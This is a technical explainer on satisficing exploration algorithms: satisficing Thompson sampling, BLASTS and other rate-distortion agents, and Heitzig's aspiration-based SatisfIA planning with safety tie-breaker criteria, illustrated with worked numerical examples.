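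### Infinitely many arms with noisy rewards

For infinitely many arms, the bound depends on δ, the chance that a new arm is good enough. The target takes at most 1 + log(1/δ) units of information to identify (one unit is about 1.44 bits), and the average information ratio is roughly proportional to 1/δ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the satisficing regret is therefore at most on the order of

√((1/δ) / (1 − α)).

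The number of arms doesn't appear in this formula. If one arm in ten is good enough, the learner needs about ten tries on average to find one, however many other arms remain. The bound gets worse as good-enough arms become rarer. If only one arm in 10,000 is good enough and the learner has only 100 pulls, the bound is no better than the loss of a learner that never finds a good arm.

The constants make the bound weak over short periods. For D = δ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, the full formula gives about 144, but rewards between 0 and 1 limit the loss to 100. At α = 0.9999, the formula gives about 1,890. Adding D/(1 − α) = 1,000 brings the bound on discounted regret to 2,890, compared with 5,000 for ordinary Thompson sampling. In this example, the theorem proves an advantage only when the learner can expect at least about 1,900 rounds, although the advantage probably appears much sooner.

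In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than this formula. Russo and Van Roy prove this with a problem in which most arms have a mean slightly below 0.5, a share δ have a mean of 0.5 or more, and the best arms are so rare that the learner is unlikely to find one. The good arms are hard to tell from the bad ones, so rejecting each bad arm takes many pulls.

When the arms' means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, most bad arms are easy to reject, and the algorithm seems to do better than its guarantee, which in this case is a regret on the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds. Russo and Van Roy ran 500 trials for each of several values of T between about 150 and 36,000, with D = 3/√T. The regret grew in proportion to √T, the best possible rate, but they have no proof that it always does. A proof would have to use the distances between the arms' means and the cutoff, as the guarantees for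 SAT-UCB and SELECT do.

### Linear bandits

Arms often share features, so trying one provides information about others. In a linear bandit, p numbers describe each arm, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The learner knows the numbers but not the p weights. For example, the same ten features might describe a few thousand films, and a user's reaction to one thriller would help the learner predict their reaction to all the others.

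With infinitely many actions, such as every possible mixture of ingredients, the exact best action again takes infinitely many bits to identify. Russo and Van Roy use a slightly blurred target, which is the action that would be best if a small random error were added to the true weights. To aim at it, the learner draws plausible weights from its beliefs, adds fresh random noise and plays the best action for the result. If its initial beliefs about the weights follow a normal distribution, this target loses at most D on average and takes at most

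(p/2) × log(1 + V/D²)

units of information to identify, where V reflects how widely the rewards could vary. When rewards lie within a range of 1, the information ratio is at most p/2. (For normally distributed rewards, it also depends on their variance.) Regret therefore depends on the number of features and not on the number of actions.

With ten features, V = 1 and D = 0.1, the formula gives about 33 bits. Identifying the best of a thousand actions takes at most 10 bits, so the blurred target improves the guarantee only if there are more than about ten billion actions or a continuous range of them. However, more precision requires little extra information in a linear bandit. Halving D adds at most one bit per feature, whereas with unrelated arms spread evenly between 0 and 1, it doubles the number of arms the learner has to try.

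### The simulations

Russo, Tse and Van Roy compared ordinary and satisficing Thompson sampling on four problems with 250 arms. They averaged the results over 5,000 runs of 500 rounds each.

| How the arms' means arise | Noise in the rewards | Tolerance D |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | None | 0.05 |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Each reward is 0 or 1 | 0.05 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 1 | Normal, variance 1 | 0.5 |
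| Linear in 250 features | Normal, variance 2 | 1.0 |

In all four, the satisficing version's regret per round fell faster in the early rounds. One can estimate the difference for the noise-free problem. The satisficing learner tries about 20 arms and then loses about 0.025 per round, for a total regret of about 22 after 500 rounds. Ordinary Thompson sampling tries well over half of the arms in that time, and its total regret is more than 60. But it eventually finds the best arm and stops losing, while the satisficing learner's loss continues, so by about round 5,000 the satisficing learner would have the higher total.

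A simulated advertising problem adds features that ads share, such as a product category. An ad's revenue depends on these features and on an effect of its own. The satisficing learner first samples weights for the features and considers only ads with the best combination of features under those weights. Among those, it plays the earliest ad whose own effect is within D of the best, or a new ad if none qualifies. Russo and Van Roy simulated 400 ads with two features, no noise and D = 1, and averaged the reward over the first 50 rounds in each of 2,000 trials.

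| Algorithm | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Satisficing Thompson sampling | 1.21 |
| Satisficing version that ignores the features | 0.79 |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 0.67 |

Ordinary Thompson sampling learns which features sell but keeps replacing good ads with untried ones. The version that ignores features settles on a good ad but can't use what it learns from one ad to choose the next. In this test, settling early helped slightly more than using the features, and doing both helped much more than either alone.

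These results show that the change to Thompson sampling works as intended when time is short. They are weaker evidence that it is the best choice, because the four 2017 problems were designed to make near-optimal arms much easier to find than the best one. The learners also started with correct beliefs about how the arms' mean rewards were generated, and neither paper compares the algorithm with other methods made for large numbers of arms.

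### A simpler rival

One such method picks a random subset of the arms, tries each once, and then always plays whichever has the highest average reward. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that this rule's regret grows at the best possible rate when rewards are 0 or 1 and there are more than √T arms. In its experiments, the rule also beat a version of UCB restricted to a subset of the arms. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) likewise found that the rule outperformed the leading algorithms over relatively short periods.

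Leaving most arms out has an effect similar to satisficing, even though the greedy learner never accepts an arm as good enough. *Information maximization for a broad variety of multi-armed bandit games* (2025) gives a formula for the size of the subset. When the arms' means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the size is proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, or about 100 arms for 10,000 rounds. The best of 100 such arms has a mean about 0.01 below the maximum on average, so the size of the subset works like a tolerance. It has to be chosen in advance from the length of the task and the distribution of rewards.

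Thompson sampling is more flexible because it can use complicated prior knowledge, such as how ads are related. When the arms are unrelated and the task is short, the greedy rule may do just as well with much less computation.

### When the tolerance doesn't help

Satisficing reduces exploration only if many actions are good enough. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. For any tolerance below 1, only the best action is acceptable, so the satisficing version behaves exactly like ordinary Thompson sampling. It rules out one action at a time and makes about 500 unrewarded pulls on average before finding the best one.

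An example in the tutorial adds another action, which pays at most half the maximum but whose reward reveals where the prize is. A sensible learner would play it once and then collect the full reward in every later round. Neither version of Thompson sampling plays it, because it isn't the best action in any plausible world. Adding a tolerance changes which action the learner looks for, but the learner still searches by playing actions that might be the one it is looking for. Information-directed sampling weighs the reward an action gives up against the information it provides, so it can choose the revealing action.

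A wrong prior can also cause problems. If the prior spreads the means evenly up to 1 but no arm has a mean above 0.6, then with D = 0.25 the version for infinitely many arms searches for a mean of at least 0.75. It rejects every arm after enough pulls and keeps trying new ones, because it treats the arms as independent and does not use the results from one arm to update its estimates of the others.

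Russo and Van Roy expect most of their ideas to carry over to problems where the learner sees a context before each choice, but they consider reinforcement learning difficult. Even ordinary Thompson sampling has to be adapted for it. If the only reward lies at one end of a long corridor, an agent that samples a new plausible model of the environment at every step keeps changing direction and almost never reaches the reward, so it has to keep the same sampled model for a whole episode.

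The designer also has to choose D by hand. The formula √(1 − α) applies to evenly spread, noise-free rewards, and the 3 in D = 3/√T was an ad hoc choice. A tolerance of 0.05 is strict if rewards range from 0 to 1, but every action meets it if rewards all lie between 0.50 and 0.54. Later agents compute their own learning target from a specified trade-off between information and reward, so the designer chooses how heavily to weigh information against reward instead of setting the tolerance.

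## Letting the agent choose how much to learn

Satisficing Thompson sampling targets the earliest arm within a hand-set tolerance D of the best, but another target might require less information for the same average loss. The designer would need to know a good deal about the problem to find that target by hand. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) instead have the agent compute a new target from its current beliefs in every round. The designer only sets the rate at which information trades off against reward.

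### The fewest bits for a given loss

Suppose there are two possible worlds and the agent considers them equally likely. In world 1, arm 1 always pays 1 and arm 2 always pays 0. In world 2, the payoffs are the other way round. Finding the best arm takes one bit of information, but an agent that only has to be right nine times out of ten needs less. The rate-distortion function from Russo and Van Roy's analysis gives the exact minimum:

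R(D) = smallest I(W; A) over all targets A whose average loss is at most D

Here W is the unknown world, A is the target action and D is the largest average loss the designer accepts. A target consists of probabilities p(a | w), the chance that the agent should play action a if the true world is w. The mutual information I(W; A) measures how much the agent has to know about the world to hit the target:

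I(W; A) = average of log(p(a | w) / q(a)) over worlds and target actions

where q(a) is the probability of action a averaged over all worlds. If the target is the same in every world, p equals q, the logarithm is zero and the agent has nothing to learn.

In the two-armed example, the target that requires the least information for an average loss of D picks the wrong arm with probability D in each world. Finding this target is mathematically the same problem as compressing a series of coin tosses while allowing some errors, which the tutorial *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) covers.

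| Average loss allowed, D | Information needed, R(D) | Exchange rate β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | unlimited |
| 0.01 | 0.92 bits | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 bits | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting one mistake in ten nearly halves the information required. The last column gives the steepness of the curve at each point, with information measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) explains that a designer can choose a point on the curve by its steepness instead of by D. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent works this way.

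### Computing the target

The agent looks for the target that minimizes

I(W; A) + β × average of (best mean − mean of the target action)²

The parameter β is the exchange rate: it says how many units of information the agent should be willing to gather to remove one unit of squared shortfall. Arumugam and Van Roy call their algorithm Blahut-Arimoto Satisficing Thompson Sampling, or BLASTS, after the two information theorists who found the method for computing the target in 1972. In each round, BLASTS does the following:

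1. Draw a number of plausible worlds from the current beliefs.
2. In each sampled world, compute every action's squared shortfall from the best action.
3. Start with a target that gives every action the same probability in every world. Then repeat two steps. First, average the target over the sampled worlds to get q(a). Then set each p(a | w) in proportion to q(a) × e^(−β × squared shortfall of a in w).
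4. Pick one of the sampled worlds at random and draw an action from its target probabilities.
5. Play the action and update the beliefs with the reward.

In step 3, the exponential favours the best action in each world, while the factor q(a) favours actions that are acceptable in many worlds, because the agent can play those without knowing which world it is in.

To see this, suppose a third arm gives a reward of 0.8 in both worlds, so its squared shortfall is 0.04. With β = 10, the probability of arm 3 starts at 33%, rises to 40%, 47% and 55% in the next three rounds of the calculation, and passes 99% by the twentieth. The agent then plays arm 3 without trying to find out which world it is in. With β = 20, arm 3's probability shrinks towards zero, and the target becomes the best arm in each world. The switch happens at about β = 17.3, where β times the squared shortfall of 0.04 equals the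 0.69 units (one bit) of information needed to find the best arm.

### The two extremes

As β grows, the exponential leaves only the best action in each sampled world. BLASTS is then the same as ordinary Thompson sampling.

At the other extreme, Arumugam and Van Roy report that BLASTS approaches uniformly random play as β goes to zero. However, *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) points out that a target that uses no information may still concentrate on the best default action. Arm 3 is such a default, and for any positive β below 17.3 the best target is to always play it. The random play probably comes from stopping the calculation early. With β = 0.001, a hundred iterations raise arm 3's probability only from 33.3% to 34.4%. If the calculation ran to convergence, an agent with a very small β would play whichever arm currently had the lowest expected squared shortfall,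 much like the greedy learners that do well when there are many arms.

### A guarantee for a moving target

Russo and Van Roy's regret bound assumes a fixed target, but the target in BLASTS changes every round. Arumugam and Van Roy's proof tracks the quantity that the agent minimizes, which is the information needed plus β times the squared shortfall. If the agent kept its old target, each observation would reduce this quantity, on average, by the information it provides about that target. Switching targets cannot increase the quantity, because the agent chooses the target that minimizes it. Since the quantity is never negative, the total information the agent gathers about its successive targets is at most the quantity's starting value.

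The resulting bound holds for a particular β, which depends on the discount factor α and on Γ, an upper limit on the information ratio:

β = (1 + α) / ((1 − α) × Γ)

With this β, for every possible target,

discounted regret ≤ 2 × √(Γ × information needed to identify the target / (1 − α²)) + 2ε / (1 − α)

where ε is the root-mean-square shortfall of the target. Both terms are at least twice as large as in Russo and Van Roy's bound. In exchange, the designer doesn't have to find a good target, because the bound holds for all of them at once, including the one that makes it smallest.

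For T rounds without discounting, β is T/Γ and the bound is 2√(Γ × T × information) + 2Tε. With ten unrelated arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is 5, so β is 2,000 for 10,000 rounds. The agent then accepts a shortfall of about 0.02 to save one unit of information. This tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as does the D = 3/√T that Russo and Van Roy set by hand. The regret bound for finding the best of the ten arms is about 680, while choosing at random would lose about 4,100. With 250 arms, the bound is about 5,250, slightly more than random choice would lose.

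The formula for β can also make the agent learn too little, because Γ is a worst-case measure of how much reward the agent gives up to gain information. In the example with three arms, Γ is 1.5. If the task lasts 15 rounds, β is 10, so BLASTS plays arm 3 every time and loses 3 in total. A single pull of arm 1 would reveal which world the agent is in. An agent that tried it once and then played the best arm would lose only 0.5 on average, and ordinary Thompson sampling does this. BLASTS takes into account how many bits a target requires, but not how easily the agent could get them. Arumugam and Van Roy suggest combining their method with better strategies for acquiring information.

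### The bandit experiments

Arumugam and Van Roy compared BLASTS with Thompson sampling on bandits with up to 250 arms whose means were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In some problems rewards were 0 or 1, and in others they had normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Each algorithm ran ten times on each problem. Both approximated their beliefs with a model trained by gradient descent, and BLASTS drew 64 worlds per round and ran at most 100 iterations.

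The exchange rate worked as intended. With small values of β, the agent played almost at random, and with large values it matched Thompson sampling. With many values in between, it settled on a good-enough arm in fewer rounds than it takes to find the best one.

Some values of β also found the best arm faster than Thompson sampling did. Arumugam and Van Roy explain this by the gap between the two best arms. If the target's average squared shortfall always stays below the square of this gap, the agent should still end up at the best arm, but the targets it pursues on the way take fewer bits to learn. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that a suitable β exists. Arumugam and Van Roy tried a range of values and plotted a selection, including the smallest one that found the best arm, while Thompson sampling had no parameter to adjust. A designer who doesn't know the gap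 can't pick that value in advance.

A second experiment, with 50 arms, avoids the problem by letting β change. In each round, the agent estimates the least squared regret it must currently incur per unit of information, and sets β to the inverse of this estimate. When the estimate is high, β is low and the agent pursues an easy target. Once the agent has resolved most of its uncertainty, β rises and it pursues the best arm. This version did clearly better than Thompson sampling when rewards were 0 or 1, and slightly better when they had normal noise. These results are better evidence than the first experiment because nobody tuned β to the problem. In this version, the agent satisfices only as a stage on the way to the best arm.

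### Learning a simplified model

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent could learn a simpler model of the environment. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) starts from Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning (PSRL), the form of Thompson sampling that samples one MDP and follows its best policy for a whole episode. PSRL keeps exploring until it knows the whole MDP, including details that hardly affect the reward.

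Their alternative, Value-equivalent Sampling for Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), adds a step before planning:

1. Find the simplified model that takes the least information about the true MDP while keeping the average distortion within a limit D.
2. Draw a plausible MDP from the current beliefs, and then draw a simplified version of it.
3. Compute the best policy for the simplified version and follow it for one episode.
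4. Update the beliefs about the true MDP.

Distortion measures how much the simplified model changes the predictions that matter for planning. Given a policy and an estimate of each state's value, a model predicts the next reward plus the value of the next state. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the original and simplified models' predictions, across all states and a chosen set of policies and value estimates. The models can differ in many details and still have zero distortion if they agree on all these predictions. A smaller set of policies and value estimates gives the simplified model fewer predictions to preserve, so the agent has less to learn.

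Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate this with an environment of many separate MDPs, where the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. PSRL tries to learn all of them, while VSRL can ignore the later ones because their rewards are so small. But small rewards can add up. With a million such MDPs, those after the first thousand account for up to 48% of the possible reward. If the limit were 1/n² instead, they would account for less than 0.1%, and the agent could safely ignore them.

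Over K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret of VSRL is at most

√(Γ × K × R(D)) + 2 × K × H × √D

The first term is the cost of learning the simplified model, and the second is the permanent loss from using it. Because the second term contains √D, the limit D must be 0.000025 or less to guarantee a permanent loss of no more than 1% of the maximum reward. The designer can also specify how many bits the agent can learn and retain, and the bound then uses the smallest distortion achievable with that many bits.

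The guarantee depends on a limit Γ on the information ratio, which Arumugam and Van Roy assume exists and leave to later work to prove. They also leave open how to run VSRL on large problems. Finding the best simplified model means searching over whole MDPs, which is far harder than assigning probabilities to a list of arms.

### A version for neural networks

*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by compressing one decision at a time. It builds on Randomized Value Functions (RVF), an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over each action's return instead of over the whole MDP. At the start of each episode, RVF draws one set of returns from this distribution, and throughout the episode it takes the action with the highest return in that set.

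The BA-RVF algorithm also draws one set of returns for the whole episode. At each step, it draws more sets and computes how far each available action falls short of the best one under each set. It then runs the Blahut-Arimoto iteration for the current state, which gives target probabilities for every sampled set. The agent draws its action from the probabilities for the set it drew at the start of the episode, so it doesn't change direction at every step.

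A neural network represents the agent's beliefs. Its main part has three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 128 units, followed by one output for each of three actions. A small additional network, called an epinet, takes the main network's features and a random vector as input. Drawing a new vector produces a new set of estimated returns. One part of the epinet, with two layers of 256 units, learns from experience. The other part stays fixed at its initial values and supplies the initial disagreement between samples. The learning part can cancel this disagreement only where the agent has collected data.

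Arumugam and colleagues tested the agent on two small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. It sees only the part of the grid near it and can turn left, turn right or move forward. The first task is a 16-by-16 room with a single goal. The second, which they designed, is a corridor with several goals whose rewards increase with distance from the start. Episodes end at a goal or after 100 steps. The team compared BA-RVF with RVF and with a DQN that explores at random, and trained each agent for 100,000 frames, with eight runs in the room and three in the corridor.

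A third task, ConfluenceSwim, joins three rivers at a common starting point. Swimming upstream often fails, and the river with the strongest current has the largest reward at its end. Even the easier rivers require sustained exploration, because the agent has to keep swimming before it sees any reward there.

Arumugam and colleagues report the results as learning curves. The agents' behaviour varied with β, and in ConfluenceSwim some agents settled for the smaller reward of an easier river. For at least one β, BA-RVF also learned the best behaviour from less data than RVF.

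The support for this second claim is weak. Arumugam and colleagues searched for β separately on each grid world, trying values from 1 to 1,000,000. They had tuned two other settings for RVF with a single run per combination and reused them for BA-RVF, so BA-RVF had one more parameter to adjust. BA-RVF overtook RVF at β = 100 in the corridor but only at β = 1,000,000 in the room. With β that high, the agent is almost indifferent only between actions whose returns differ by less than about 0.001, so it is nearly the same as RVF. In ConfluenceSwim, Arumugam and colleagues treat β = 1,000,000 as equivalent to RVF. The advantage in the room may therefore be due more to chance than to satisficing.

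The 10,000-fold difference between the two grid worlds also means that β is no easier to choose than a tolerance. A suitable value depends on how much the actions' returns differ, which can be very little when a task has many steps. If a goal worth 1 is 27 steps away and the agent takes one step the wrong way and one step back, the detour reduces its return by about 0.015 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99. The squared shortfall is then about 0.0002, so with β = 100 the agent hardly distinguishes the wrong move from the right one. Arumugam and colleagues say that β needs tuning for each problem and suggest looking for ways to adapt it automatically.

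β also doesn't limit the loss over a whole episode. The agent measures each action's shortfall as if it will play perfectly afterwards, but it may fall short again at later steps. An agent that gives up 0.01 at each of 50 steps loses about 0.4 in total.

### How far the method has gone

The largest test found of an agent that computes its own learning target is the two MiniGrid tasks, with 100,000 frames and a network small enough for a single graphics card. Arumugam and colleagues describe their experiments as simple illustrations and leave a large-scale test to future work. Running the iteration at every step makes BA-RVF slower than RVF, and they suggest training a second network to imitate its choices.

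*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) adapts the Blahut-Arimoto iteration to compress the states and actions of an MDP. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) comes closest to bringing these methods to language models, but it leaves out the compression. It implements PSRL with three language models. One describes in words what the agent knows and doesn't know, another proposes a plausible environment that fits this description, and the third picks the best action for that environment. In Wordle, the agent tracks only the possible target words instead of a full model of the game. This saves a lot of bookkeeping without giving up any reward, because the target word determines everything else. The agent aimed for the optimal policy throughout, and it explored better than three other designs for language model agents.

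### Saving information and limiting the goal

The agents that do compress their targets still prefer more reward to less. In the example with three arms, an agent with β = 10 plays arm 3 for a reward of 0.8 only because finding a better arm would take too much information. Its behavior looks like that of a learner satisfied with any arm above S = 0.5. But if someone tells both that they are in world 1, the learner with the aspiration level can stay with arm 3, while the agent with β = 10 switches to arm 1 because it no longer needs any information to find the best arm.

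Scaling up the rewards has a similar effect. If all the rewards in the example increase by a third, the squared shortfall of arm 3 increases by 78%. At β = 10, this is enough to make the agent look for the best arm. For the learner with S = 0.5, the same change puts arm 3 even further above that level.

The exchange rate is thus closer to Stigler's theory of costly search than to a fixed aspiration level. In his Nobel lecture, which Arumugam and Van Roy quote, Simon said that one can satisfice by finding either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. VSRL does the first. It computes the best policy for its simplified model, so it will use any way to get more reward that the model contains.

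The safety arguments for satisficing rely on a bounded goal, which has a level above which extra reward no longer counts. These agents have no such level. Their search for more reward is limited only by how much information they would still need to find it, and that amount falls as they gain experience or get help from outside.

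## Planning to reach a chosen expected return

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project that designs agents to aim for a chosen expected return without trying to exceed it. A satisficer that has to bring home at least 20 apples can bring home 500. A SatisfIA agent with an aspiration of 20 has to bring home 20 on average, so a policy that averages 500 fails, as does one that averages zero.

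The return can be any quantity that adds up over a task, whether or not more of it is better. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, give global mean temperature and a client's body weight as examples. Their team hopes to avoid the extreme actions that can result from maximizing a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what an agent's designers want. Many policies usually share the same expected return, so a designer can choose among them by other criteria, such as safety.

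### The returns that are still possible

The algorithm plans with a world model, which predicts each action's expected reward and the probability of each next state. The agent must observe its current state, the task must end after a limited number of steps, and no state can occur twice. The last condition is easy to meet, because a designer can include the time in each state.

Before it acts, the agent computes feasibility intervals, the ranges of expected returns it can still bring about. In a final state nothing more can happen, so the interval is [0, 0]. From there the agent works backwards:

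- The lower end of an action's interval is its expected reward plus the average of the next states' lower ends, weighted by their probabilities. The upper end is the same sum with the next states' upper ends.
- The lower end of a state's interval is the lowest of its actions' lower ends, and the upper end is the highest of their upper ends.

The upper ends are the expected returns of a maximizer, and the lower ends are those of an agent that collects as little as possible.

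Heitzig and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that shops for apples. At the market it can buy either 3 or 6 apples, so the interval there is [3, 6]. The robot has three ways to start the day.

| First action | What happens | Feasibility interval |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | Always reaches the market | [3, 6] |
| Take the bus | Reaches the market two times in three, otherwise returns with nothing | [2, 4] |
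| Stay at home | No apples | [0, 0] |

The interval at the start is therefore [0, 6], and the robot can achieve any average in that range and no other.

A trivial way for the robot to average 2.5 apples is to toss a weighted coin in the morning, then collect as many apples as possible with a probability of 42% and none otherwise. Heitzig and colleagues reject this method because an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate might use it to choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm looks for more moderate actions at each step.

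### Mixing two actions

In each state, the agent does the following:

1. Give every action its own aspiration, as close to the state's aspiration as the action's feasibility interval allows.
2. Pick one action whose aspiration is at or below the state's, and one whose aspiration is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random. The probability of the higher one is (state's aspiration − lower aspiration) / (higher aspiration − lower aspiration).
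4. Take the chosen action and observe the next state.
5. Measure how far up the action's feasibility interval its aspiration lies, and place the next state's aspiration equally far up that state's interval.

Suppose two actions end the task with returns of 2 and 10, and the aspiration is 4. The formula gives (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25, so the agent takes the second action 25% of the time and the first 75%. The average return is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.

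For step 5, suppose the agent has taken an action with the interval [2, 10] and an aspiration of 6, which is halfway up the interval. The action leads with equal probability to a state with the interval [0, 6] or one with the interval [4, 14]. The agent's next aspiration is again halfway up, so it is 3 in the first state and 9 in the second, which average 6. The agent doesn't need to subtract the reward it has just received, because the action's interval includes the expected reward while the next states' intervals do not. If the action also gave a reward of 5, its interval would be [7, 15], and an aspiration of 11, still halfway up, would lead to the same aspirations of 3 and 9.

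The proof that the expected return matches the first aspiration also works backwards from the end. In a final state, the only feasible aspiration is zero, and the agent meets it. For earlier states, the reward plus the next states' intervals average out to the action's interval, and the same is true of points at the same relative position in each interval. So if the agent meets its aspiration on average from every possible next state, it also meets the action's aspiration on average. Mixing the two actions as in step 3 then gives the state's aspiration. The proof holds for any pair of actions the agent picks in step 2, as long as the world model is correct and the first aspiration is feasible.

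### The same average with different risks

The robot can reach an average of 2.5 apples in two ways. If in step 2 it picks staying at home and walking, the aspirations for those actions are 0 and 3, so it walks five times out of six and buys 3 apples. If it picks the bus, 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that action's interval, so it takes the bus for certain. When it reaches the market, its aspiration becomes 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, so it buys 6 apples 25% of the time.

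| Plan | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home or walk | 17% | 83% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Take the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Both plans fulfill the task exactly, but the results of the second vary almost twice as much.

Step 1 is meant to limit this variation. Suppose the robot can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has an aspiration of one apple. If it buys one on the first day, its aspiration for the second day is 0. If it buys none, its aspiration for the second day is 1. Either way, it ends up with exactly one apple. If it had instead set each action's aspiration halfway up the action's interval, it would have bought an apple with probability 1/2 on each day, and half of the time it would have ended up with either none or two.

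The same step can lead to extreme behavior. If the state's aspiration lies outside an action's interval, the action's aspiration is set to one end of that interval, and an agent that takes this action behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. For example, if the aspiration is 5 and the two available actions have intervals [0, 4] and [6, 10], the agent takes each action half of the time. It then has to get the maximum of 4 after the first action and the minimum of 6 after the second. Heitzig and colleagues suggest basing the intervals on two more moderate policies instead of the maximizer's and the minimizer's, which makes the behavior less extreme but also narrows the range of aspirations the agent can accept.

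Step 5 adds variation too. In the example with aspirations of 3 and 9, the agent could have aimed for 6 in both next states, because both intervals contain it. A simpler rule would do this by subtracting each reward from the aspiration and aiming for the rest. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) shows why that rule can't guarantee the right average. In its example, the agent has an aspiration of 10, and its first action pays either 15 or 1 with equal probability. If it gets 15, it has exceeded its aspiration and can't reduce its total. If it gets 1, it collects 9 more and ends with 10. Its average is therefore 12.5. To average 10, it would have to settle for a total of 5 after getting 1, to offset the 15 it could have received instead. A goal about the average requires this, but few users would want it for a task that occurs only once.

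Aiming for an average makes more sense for a weekly errand. In an example by Heitzig and colleagues, a household eats 21 apples a week and wants to keep 5 in reserve. Each week it sets its aspiration to 21 + (5 − current stock), so if one trip brings home too few apples, the next week's aspiration is higher.

### A range of acceptable returns

Requiring an exact average restricts the agent more than most tasks need. The method in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer specify a range instead. If two actions are worth 2 and 10, an aspiration of [3, 5] allows the agent to take the second action with any probability from 12.5% to 37.5%, while an exact aspiration of 4 allows only 25%.

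In their algorithm, the agent picks one action freely and a second that pulls the average in the opposite direction. It uses the leeway to give the first action the highest probability that keeps the expected return within the range. If the first action is the one worth 2, the agent can take it 87.5% of the time instead of 75%.

An action with later consequences gets its own range. The agent slides a copy of the state's range into the action's feasibility interval and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. It can also shrink the copy on purpose, which gives the free choice a higher probability now but leaves less freedom later. Dima and colleagues suggest removing an equal amount at each step, so that over ten steps the range loses a tenth of its original width each time and ends as a single point.

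The agent starts as a satisficer if the upper end of the range is the highest feasible return, because any return above the lower end is then acceptable. However, it doesn't always remain one. For example, suppose the agent's aspiration is "at least 4", or [4, 10], for an action with the interval [2, 10], and the action again leads to a state with the interval [0, 6] or [4, 14]. If the agent reaches the second state, its new range is [7.25, 13.25], so it would no longer accept a policy that achieves the maximum of 14, although the original aspiration had no effective upper limit.

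### Safety criteria as tie-breakers

The mixing step produces the right average whichever actions the agent picks, so a designer can use any criteria to pick them. Dima and colleagues discuss several such criteria.

| Criterion | Actions it favors |
|---|---|
| Variance | Those after which the return varies little |
| Information gain | Those that help to correct an imperfect world model |
| Disordering potential | Those that keep the agent away from states where it could make the future very unpredictable |
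| Deviation from a default policy | Those that a trusted policy, such as one learned from people, would also be likely to choose |

Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. It is the entropy of the sequence of future states under the policy that makes this entropy as high as possible, and the agent can compute it backwards like the feasibility intervals:

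potential of a state = log(sum over actions of e^(potential of the action))

potential of an action = average over next states of (potential of the next state − log of its probability)

When each action has only one possible outcome, the potential is the natural logarithm of the number of possible futures. A robot in an empty corridor with two possible futures has a potential of 0.7, while one in front of a control panel with a thousand has a potential of 6.9. The measure doesn't depend on how harmful the futures are, so a thousand ways to arrange cushions count as just as bad as a thousand ways to set the controls of a power plant.

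Criteria that look only one step ahead can lead to the extreme actions they are meant to prevent. In an example from the project, a robot has a week to bring home 14 apples and can gain or eat up to 6 a day. A criterion that penalizes aspirations far from the middle of the feasibility interval makes it collect 6, 6 and 2 apples on the first three days and then rest. A criterion that penalizes large daily changes makes it wait for four days and then collect 2, 6 and 6.

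The variance criterion has a similar problem. Dima and colleagues suggest a quick version that prefers actions whose aspirations are close to the state's. For the robot with an aspiration of 2.5 apples, this version favors the bus, whose aspiration is exactly 2.5, although the bus leads to more variation than the alternative. A farsighted version would account for this variation by computing the variance of the whole plan, but that requires knowing how the agent will act in every later state. Dima and colleagues therefore provide a variant of the algorithm that computes the probabilities of all actions in each state before drawing one.

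They also warn against always picking the action with the best combined safety score, because the score may leave something out and maximizing it would bring back the original problem. Their agent picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−β × weighted sum of the penalties). With a small β it chooses almost evenly among the actions, and with a large β it nearly always takes the one with the smallest weighted sum. They regard the randomness as a safety measure too, because a randomly drawn action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

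However, the criteria only break ties among ways of meeting the aspiration. If the action worth 10 is dangerous and the only other action is worth 2, an agent with an aspiration of 4 still has to take the dangerous action a quarter of the time. An aspiration range of [3, 5] reduces this to an eighth of the time. To rule the action out, the designer has to lower the aspiration or make the danger a separate measure.

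### Several measures at once

The algorithm by Dima and colleagues can handle several measures, such as the number of apples, the number of oranges and the money spent. The aspiration is then a set of acceptable combinations of expected totals. To have the agent buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, a designer would specify

apples ≥ 0, oranges ≥ 0, cost ≤ apples + oranges = 10.

The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The agent never adds the measures into a single score, so it can't trade one off against another beyond what the set allows.

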